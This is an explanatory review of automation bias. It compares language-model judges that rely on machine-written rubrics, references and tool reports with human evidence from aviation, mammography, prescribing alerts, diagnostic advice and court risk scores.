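# Automation bias in AI evaluators that rely on machine-generated criteria, reports and references

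## What is automation bias, and what aids do AI evaluators use?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, and so to repeat the aid's mistakes. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and later researchers found it in medicine and other fields where people make decisions with a computer's help. The aid may be a warning message, a risk score or a mark on an X-ray. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now work as evaluators, grading other models' answers, often with the help of a checklist, a reference answer or a software report that another machine produced. These models take the role of the aid's human user, as Liu and Gao (2026) point out in *Trusting the Tool* about models that audit computer code. Experiments test whether the models also make the human user's mistakes, using concepts from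 the older research on people.

### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias is usually defined as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. The definition comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes it. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

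*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early case of the commission error. In a 1992 simulator study led by Mosier, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

Omission errors are harder to attribute to the aid, because people also miss things without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore compared people with and without an aid on identical events in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and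 pressed other buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone. The flights contained 100 of these map and gauge events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response.

The experimenters built twelve failures into the aid. It gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experimenters told both groups that the gauges were 100% reliable and told the aided group that its aid was not. Students could therefore always find the right response on the screen.

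Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. The unaided group received no recommendations, so it has no comparable rate. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, though it was right 94% of the time in both its announcements and its recommendations.

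The abstract of the 1999 paper states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true for the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events, participants with the aid did better on average, according to the figures from Skitka's NASA report in the table. The table's middle row is calculated from the other two by subtraction.

| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
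| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

So the same aid made people worse on the cases it got wrong but better overall. The participants were students doing a simplified task, and the exact rates may not hold for pilots, let alone for people in other jobs. But the pattern is a reason not to treat a high rate of automation bias as proof that an aid should be removed.

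Complacency, a concept related to automation bias, is slack monitoring of a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Roughly, complacency describes how someone watches a system, and automation bias describes the decision that follows. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they consider close to complacency, people follow the aid without consulting contrary evidence that is within reach. In the strong form, people see the evidence and follow the aid anyway. Both forms require contrary evidence to be available, so Jovchevski and colleagues would not call a pilot biased for obeying a bad navigation instruction that no instrument contradicts.

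Disuse, the opposite fault, means neglecting an aid that would have improved the decision. False alarms often cause it. An evaluator that ignored every tool report would show no automation bias but might still be a bad evaluator, so a fair test has to include aids that are right.

### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or passes the output of another model or of a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),

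 describes three common formats. The judge may give a single response a score, say from 1 to 10; it may pick the better of two responses; or it may rate a response against a reference answer, which is an answer shown to the judge as the standard of correctness.

Many judges also work from a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for assessing performance. In practice, it is often a list of weighted yes/no checks. People can write rubrics, but a language model can cheaply write thousands of them, which are called model-written rubrics.

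*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example of a judgement on a medical question. The task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man should receive in the first four hours of treatment. He weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction carries risks.

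From such questions and reference answers, OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the rubrics. This one has seven criteria. Two are "essential": the response must apply the formula, and it must recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Three are "important", one is "optional", and one describes a "pitfall" to avoid. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then serves as the judge. In one version of the method it checks a candidate answer against each criterion separately, and the verdicts combine into a score:

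score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₇c₇) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall avoided. The seven weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that met everything except the dose recommendation would score 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81. That loss is fair if 150 is the right dose, but if the reference answer had the dose wrong, a better answer would lose just as much. In another version, the judge receives all the criteria at once, weighs them itself and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

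Such verdicts serve as test scores. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and its marks rank the competing systems. Verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each and shifts towards the answers that scored higher. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this in a simple form, where the judge answers True or False to one criterion, and True scores the criterion's weight while False scores zero. A wrong verdict misplaces a system in the ranking when used as a test score, and the model can learn from it when used as a reward. The two uses also need separate checks, since *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that choices in setting up a judge do not always affect the quality of its verdicts and their usefulness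 in the same way.

The machine-made aids that may reach a judge differ in how they go wrong:

- A model-written rubric can leave out a serious fault or demand something pointless. One rubric of Gunjal and colleagues requires a chemistry answer to explain "immulcifiers", apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers" that the rubric-writing model carried over from the question.
- A reference answer can be false, or it can be one of several good answers. Gunjal and colleagues allow for references written by experts or by stronger language models.
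- A tool report can contain a false assurance, which is a wrong statement that something is in order, or a false alarm, a wrong statement that something is amiss. Liu and Gao study reports from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.
- An earlier judge's score, critique or verdict can be mistaken. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, survey systems in which one model receives these and acts as a judge of judges.

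A judge that misses a fault because it accepts a false assurance makes a commission error, since it follows a wrong statement. An omission error occurs only when the judge misses a fault that the aid doesn't mention, either because the rubric has no criterion for it or because the report leaves it out.

### How to tell over-reliance from other errors

A wrong verdict from an evaluator given a wrong aid is alone weak evidence of automation bias, since the evaluator might have made the same mistake without the aid. A better test compares the same evaluator's verdicts on the same cases with no aid, a correct aid and a wrong aid.

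Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) used this design with 120 medical students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. The students missed planted prescribing errors in 49.1% of cases without computer alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong ones. Each student had a drug reference to check the alerts against. Because people remember cases, the researchers randomly assigned different ones to the three conditions. An experimenter can show the same case every time to a language model that starts afresh on each run. Liu and Gao do this with computer code, changing only the accompanying notes. They also compare false notes with true notes about the same operations, which separates the effect of a note being false from the effect of having a note.

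An error counts as over-reliance only if the aid was wrong, the evaluator could have judged correctly without it, and the verdict moved towards the aid. The override rate measures how often a wrong aid displaces an answer that the model gets right unaided. If a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right alone, and a wrong rubric turns 20 of those 80 into errors, the override rate is 25%. Counting all 40 errors as over-reliance, including the 20 the judge made alone, would double the apparent problem. Even 25% may be a little high, because models can answer the same input differently on different runs, so some of the 20 might have changed without any rubric.

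Some judges have no way to check the aid. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns answers to questions about images, the judge receives the answer and one criterion but not the image, so it cannot tell whether the criterion misdescribes the image. Other judges make mistakes even when the aid is sound. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their checking of detailed criteria. Trusting the rubric less would not help, because the weakness is in applying it.

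The harder case is a judge that misses an error because it follows its instructions. An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all seven criteria and also recommend a drug that would harm the patient. A judge instructed only to check each criterion, such as whether the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, should mark all seven as met, so the harmful answer gets full marks. The judge has done its job correctly, but the system as a whole has missed the error. The responsibility lies with the people who made the listed criteria the only grounds for the score.

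The single rating from 1 to 10 is different if the instructions ask the judge to rate the quality of the whole response. If the judge marks the answer down for the harmful drug without a rubric but passes it with one, it has relied on the rubric instead of doing its own checking. Diagnosing automation bias therefore depends as much on the wording of the judge's instructions as on its verdict.

### When an imperfect aid still helps

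An aid can cause automation bias and be worth having, as the flight experiment showed. Let p be the probability that the aid is right on a given case. Let g be the average number of errors it saves per case when it is right, and h the average number it adds per case when it is wrong. The aid reduces errors overall if pg is greater than (1 − p)h, which rearranges to:

p > h / (g + h)

In Skitka's experiment, the aid added about 11.2 correct responses over the 88 events it got right, so g is about 0.13. It reduced correct responses by about 6.2 over the 12 events it got wrong, so h is about 0.52. These values put the break-even point at roughly 0.80. The aid was right on 0.88 of events, a little above the break-even point, and the aided group gave about five more correct responses than the unaided group.

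The formula treats every error as equally harmful. If a missed fault does more damage than a false alarm, g and h must reflect the harm the errors cause as well as their number. Both values also depend on how the aid is used. A user who checks more will usually lower h, though this may take more time.

There is good evidence that g can be large for model judges. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had altered to make it worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. Estimating h requires a different experiment, in which the judge receives a rubric, reference or report that the experimenter knows is wrong.

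## How often do clinicians follow wrong computer advice or miss what it does not flag?

Clinicians sometimes follow wrong computer advice and overlook what an aid does not flag, at measured rates ranging from 7% in an experiment with pathologists to about two thirds in one with medical students. These rates are not directly comparable because the experimenters planted different numbers of errors and counted them differently. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where readers (the radiologists and other clinicians who examine mammograms, or breast X-rays) have long worked with software. A biopsy or the next screening round usually shows whether the reader or the software was correct.

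### How detection software marks a mammogram

Computer-aided detection software analyses a digitised mammogram and places a mark, called a prompt, on each region that looks suspicious. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied R2 ImageChecker. Its prompts only show where to look, and readers must judge for themselves whether the spot is cancer. Readers in the study were told to examine the films before looking at the prompts.

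An early evaluation found that the program prompted around 90% of cancers but placed about two prompts on every case. Fewer than 1% of women in a screening programme have cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, so almost all prompts fall on harmless tissue. In one study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the prompts, according to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

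Readers make a commission error when they recall a healthy woman because of a false prompt, and an omission error when they miss a cancer because it has no prompt. When the software fails to mark a cancer, it either leaves the whole mammogram without prompts or places them only in the wrong areas. Readers may take a mammogram without prompts to mean that there is nothing to find, while misplaced prompts may draw their attention away from the tumour.

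Reading the films before seeing the computer's prompts does not fully protect against following wrong prompts or missing what the software leaves unmarked. A reader must find a suspicious mass and then decide what it is, and a wrong prompt can affect both steps. In an experiment from *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, wrong prompts made participants more likely to mistake a cancer they had found for a benign mass. A reader who notices a faint shadow before seeing the prompts could also dismiss it afterwards because the software did not mark it.

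### Cancers the software failed to mark

Alberdi and colleagues started from a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software. On average, the prompts made no significant difference. But the trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to prompt, too few to show how readers responded to such failures. The researchers therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and the software had failed on 20 of those cancers.

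Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with prompts and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. To check whether the new cases were harder, the researchers gave the same set to 19 other readers without prompts, who recalled 68%. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct with prompts | Correct without prompts |
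| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers on blank mammograms. Six experienced readers, who were told where each cancer was, helped the researchers identify six of these cancers that probably did not show on the films. With those six cancers excluded, readers with prompts still recalled only 33% of the remaining cancers, compared with 54% for readers without prompts.

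The main weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with prompts also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped, and somewhat better on normal cases. If its readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, that would explain some of this pattern. But the gap was 25 percentage points on blank mammograms and only 9 on correctly marked cancers, so reluctance probably does not explain all of it.

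The readers also had some reason to trust a mammogram without prompts. In each 60-case set of the original trial, the mammograms without prompts included one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases. In the new set they included 9 cancers and 18 normal cases. Nobody told the readers about the change, and some did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful because fewer of them were distracting. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the absence of prompts could be rational. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when the software fails than of how often patients come to harm.

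Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the original trial, where the same people had read every case under both conditions. They suspected that the average of no effect concealed gains for some readers and losses for others. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without prompts, and each reader's skill by a standard index:

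skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases the reader does not recall. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The researchers then estimated the chance of a correct recall, with and without prompts, for each combination of skill and difficulty.

The software raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct readings out of nearly 2,000. For the six most skilled readers, sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct readings out of 89. The software had correctly prompted 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the hardest.

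This result is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues chose how to divide the readers and the cases after seeing where the effects lay. Readers who score best in one session also tend to score lower in another by chance alone, although the researchers argue that this did not matter much here. When they split the cancers by whether the prompts were right or wrong, neither group showed a significant effect. The harm to the best readers may come from missing prompts, but the analysis does not establish that.

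In a newer experiment, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers as they judged 60 mammography cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a current commercial AI tool (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 2026). On the 14 cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47 unaided. That change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so less thorough searching may be only part of the explanation.

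Readers unexpectedly recalled fewer healthy women with false prompts than without them. On normal cases that the AI had marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that the tool gave a score with each prompt, and a low score may reassure a reader even though the prompt is a false alarm. In one normal case, the three prompts had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers marking something for recall fell from six to two.

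The same people read the same cases twice, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the 2004 study. But every reader did the unaided session first, and in the second session they recalled fewer women both when the AI missed a cancer and when it raised a false alarm. A general shift towards fewer recalls between sessions could explain part of both results.

### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

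Some software suggests a conclusion as well as marking regions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded to such suggestions. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which low categories mean normal or benign and high categories mean that cancer is likely. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

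| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience reduced automation bias, particularly when the suggested category was too high, but did not eliminate it. On the researchers' measure of bias towards such suggestions, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The 11 inexperienced radiologists had interpreted mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

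The size of these differences is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system. José Daniel Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than deployed systems have, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients.

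The experiment also had no unaided condition, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated 70% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 50. Calculating an override rate also requires knowing their unaided accuracy.

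In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false markings as unremarkable when they read them unaided, but only 23.3% when they saw the markings. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

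The six skilled readers in the British mammography trial seem to contradict this pattern, since their performance fell the most. The type of error may explain the difference, because an experienced reader can examine and reject a false marking but has nothing to examine when a prompt is missing. Years of experience are also not the same as skill at telling cancers from normal cases, and the mammography result is itself uncertain.

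*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias in a pathology experiment. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned judgements they had made correctly alone in favour of wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

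People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when uncertain.

### Prescribing alerts and the break-even point

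Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe electronically for nine patient scenarios each: three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Every scenario included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The researchers judged that prescribing it would be a potentially lethal error in one scenario, a serious error in five and a significant error in three. Correct alerts flagged the dangerous drug, while incorrect alerts missed it and flagged a safe drug instead. In each scenario with an incorrect alert, students could therefore both prescribe the dangerous drug (an omission error) and wrongly avoid the safe one (a commission error).

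The students knew that the alerts were "highly accurate" but sometimes wrong, and the researchers told them to always check the built-in drug reference. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they made each kind of error. An omission error means prescribing the dangerous drug without correcting it, and a commission error means leaving out the safe drug.

| Scenario | Omission, no alerts | Omission, correct alerts | Omission, incorrect alerts | Commission, no alerts | Commission, incorrect alerts |
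| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 64.3% |

Complex scenarios required students to prescribe eight drugs instead of three, but neither complexity nor interruptions detectably changed automation bias. The students missed about half of the dangerous drugs even in the simple scenarios without alerts, so those scenarios may already have been hard. They also overrode the correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios.

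The false alert and the missing alert always appeared together, so the missing alert may not be the only cause of the rise in omission errors. Students who had just dealt with a false alert could have assumed they had solved the scenario's only problem. They also had little prescribing experience and were working on imaginary patients, so experienced doctors might have different error rates.

The paper's abstract states that in simple scenarios correct support cut omission errors "by 38.3%" and incorrect support raised them by 33.3%. These are percentage points: omissions fell from 45.8% to 7.5% and rose from 45.8% to 79.2%. As a relative reduction, the benefit of correct alerts was about 84%. Percentage points are what the break-even formula from the previous section needs, with the gain g at 38.3 and the harm h at 33.3:

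p > 33.3 / (38.3 + 33.3) ≈ 0.47

So the alerts would reduce missed prescribing errors overall if they were right in more than about 47% of simple scenarios. For complex scenarios the threshold is about 41%.

This calculation leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld because of false alerts. Incorrect support raised these commission errors by 65.8 points in simple scenarios, and correct support did not significantly change them. If withholding a needed drug is as bad as prescribing a dangerous one, h becomes 33.3 + 65.8 = 99.1, and the threshold rises to about 72%.

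The formula also assumes that people use the aid in the same way however reliable it is. The students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate. If the alerts had been wrong half the time, the students would probably have noticed and trusted them less, which would have reduced both the gain and the harm.

Hospitals do not always know how reliable an aid is. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A clinician who sees one patient at a time could hardly have worked out those rates.

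### Detection software in routine use

Cancers and software failures are far more common in laboratory studies than in screening clinics. Results from clinics show whether the aid is worth having, but usually not why a reader made a mistake.

The older software did poorly on this test. A 2007 study of more than 429,000 mammograms by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues found that specificity fell significantly and biopsies rose by 20% after centres introduced detection software, according to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. Diagnostic Imaging reported that many radiologists rejected the study's design and conclusions, though prominent ones agreed that misuse of the software was a concern. Other studies found no improvement in accuracy either, according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*.

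The fall in specificity contrasts with the results of Alberdi and colleagues, whose readers recalled slightly fewer healthy women when they had prompts. A clinic's mix of cases may explain the difference. At about two prompts per mammogram, readers see around two thousand prompts for every thousand women, fewer than ten of whom have cancer. Even if readers dismiss nearly all the false prompts, the few they accept can cause many needless recalls.

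Another study of the older software, which Patient Care also covered, separated cancers the software had marked from those it had not. Doctors found 82.7% of marked cancers without the software and 83.1% with it, a gain of 0.4 points. For unmarked cancers, the figure fell from 37.4% to 30.1%, a loss of 7.3 points. At these rates, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers (7.3/(7.3 + 0.4)) before it increased the number found. This threshold is approximate because a gain as small as 0.4 points is hard to measure precisely. But it shows how an aid that marks most cancers can still fail to help, since doctors already find most of those cancers without it.

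Newer AI has done better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read each examination without the marks.

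Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. The final results, published in 2026, also cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. These include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

| Final MASAI results | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
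| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, which meets the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. If radiologists overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, the additional cancers they found outnumbered the ones they missed for that reason.

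The trial does not rule out automation bias. It compared screening by AI and usually one radiologist with screening by two radiologists and no AI, so it did not test whether a radiologist working without AI would have found a particular cancer that the AI did not flag. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Conti and colleagues note that an early analysis found more cancers still confined to where they began (60 compared with 38), which could point to overdiagnosis.

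Software that marks suspicious growths on colonoscopy video has produced similar gains. In a trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But doctors may do worse without the software once they have used it. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres began using it. The study compared the three months before with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. Loss of skill is a different problem from automation bias, but it would make doctors less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

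### Advice from language models

A language model can offer a physician a diagnosis and an argument for it. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of flawed advice of this kind in a randomised trial published in 2026, which Sánchez reviews. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

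The physicians who received the flawed advice reasoned less accurately despite their training. The trial cannot show whether training helped, because it included no untrained physicians. It also had no group working without advice, so, like the BI-RADS experiment, it measures the difference between better and worse advice, not how many correct judgements the wrong advice turned into errors.

Physicians can also benefit too little from good advice. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but they suggest poor prompting, attachment to first impressions and dismissal of correct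 suggestions as possible reasons.

Sánchez proposes one explanation for both over-reliance and missed benefit. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram quickly by looking at the spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Physicians who cannot easily tell good advice from bad may accept some errors and reject some correct answers. Neither trial tested this explanation.

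## Do judges, caseworkers and recruiters follow risk scores in the same way?

They do not. Judges in Virginia followed a recommendation for lighter punishment in fewer than half of cases, while a recommendation in Kentucky made judges much more willing to release people without bail money. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often went against scores that a software fault had made wrong. Risk scores also predict what a person will do, and often nobody learns whether the prediction was right, a difficulty that radiologists mostly avoid.

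### What a risk score tells an official

A risk score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to do something, such as commit a crime or miss a court date. Most risk scores in American courts come from weighted checklists, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). Designers study old court and police records to find which facts are associated with later offences, and assign points to each.

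*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces in full the checklist that Kentucky used for bail from 2011 to 2013. Judges heard the risk label it produced but not the score. A defendant who already had a case pending got 7 points. Previous misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address each added 2. Someone with all four scored 13, the top of the "moderate" band. One previous felony conviction would have raised the total to 14 and the label to "high".

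Four places that researchers have studied show how much the advice and the freedom to reject it can vary.

| Place and decision | What the official sees | What it takes to go against the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia, sentencing of nonviolent offenders | A ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, if the defendant scores as low-risk | Nothing |
| Kentucky, bail | A risk level and, from June 2011, a recommendation against money bail for low and moderate levels | A few words of explanation |
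| Dane County, Wisconsin, bail | Three risk scores and a recommendation for or against cash bail | Nothing |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls about child neglect or abuse | A score from 1 to 20 and, for some high-risk cases, a "mandatory" label | A supervisor's approval, if the case has the label |

All these officials have information besides the score. In Dane County, for instance, the judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the incident and may hear about the defendant's job and family. Officials may also have aims that the score leaves out. A sentence can serve as punishment as well as prevention, so a judge who rejects an accurate prediction has not necessarily made a mistake.

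### Why mistakes are hard to count

A judge will find out if a released defendant commits another crime, but will never find out whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. It means they can't use the simplest test of over-reliance, counting how often officials follow a score that turns out to be wrong.

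Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid part of the problem by showing judges the score in a random selection of cases. They compare cash bail, which requires a deposit, with a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court. A judge errs by granting a signature bond to someone who then offends, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

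Researchers can count errors of the first type but not the second. However, the second type equals the share of all defendants who would behave well on a signature bond, which is unknown, minus the share who received one and did behave well. Calling the unknown share w, the calculation is:

error rate = (share given a signature bond who offend) + w − (share given a signature bond who behave well)

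Both shares in brackets are out of all defendants. Because the cases with the score are selected at random, w is the same, on average, with and without the score, so subtracting one error rate from the other removes w. Researchers can therefore estimate whether the score reduces mistakes without knowing how many mistakes judges make.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

In Dane County, court staff gave judges a printout of the risk score only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the printout had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

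That average hides a change. The table, calculated from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues, separates cases by what the score recommended.

| Score's recommendation | Judge required cash bail, score not shown | Judge required cash bail, score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score moved judges' decisions towards it, sometimes towards cash bail and sometimes away from it, and these shifts almost cancelled out. Judges agreed with the score in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when they saw it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Because agreement was already high without the score, a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that judges relied on it. When judges saw a recommendation for cash bail, they still went against it almost half the time.

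The extra agreement did not make the decisions detectably better. Applying the formula above to Imai and colleagues' counts gives an error rate that was 1.7 points lower for new crimes when the score was shown, but 0.8 points higher for missed court dates and 2.0 points higher for new violent crimes. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

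They also estimated what would happen if the score's recommendation replaced the judge's decision. For missed court dates and violent crimes, the score alone made significantly more errors than judges did, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. This comparison counts both types of error equally, so a county that feared new crimes much more than needless bail might prefer the score's harsher recommendations.

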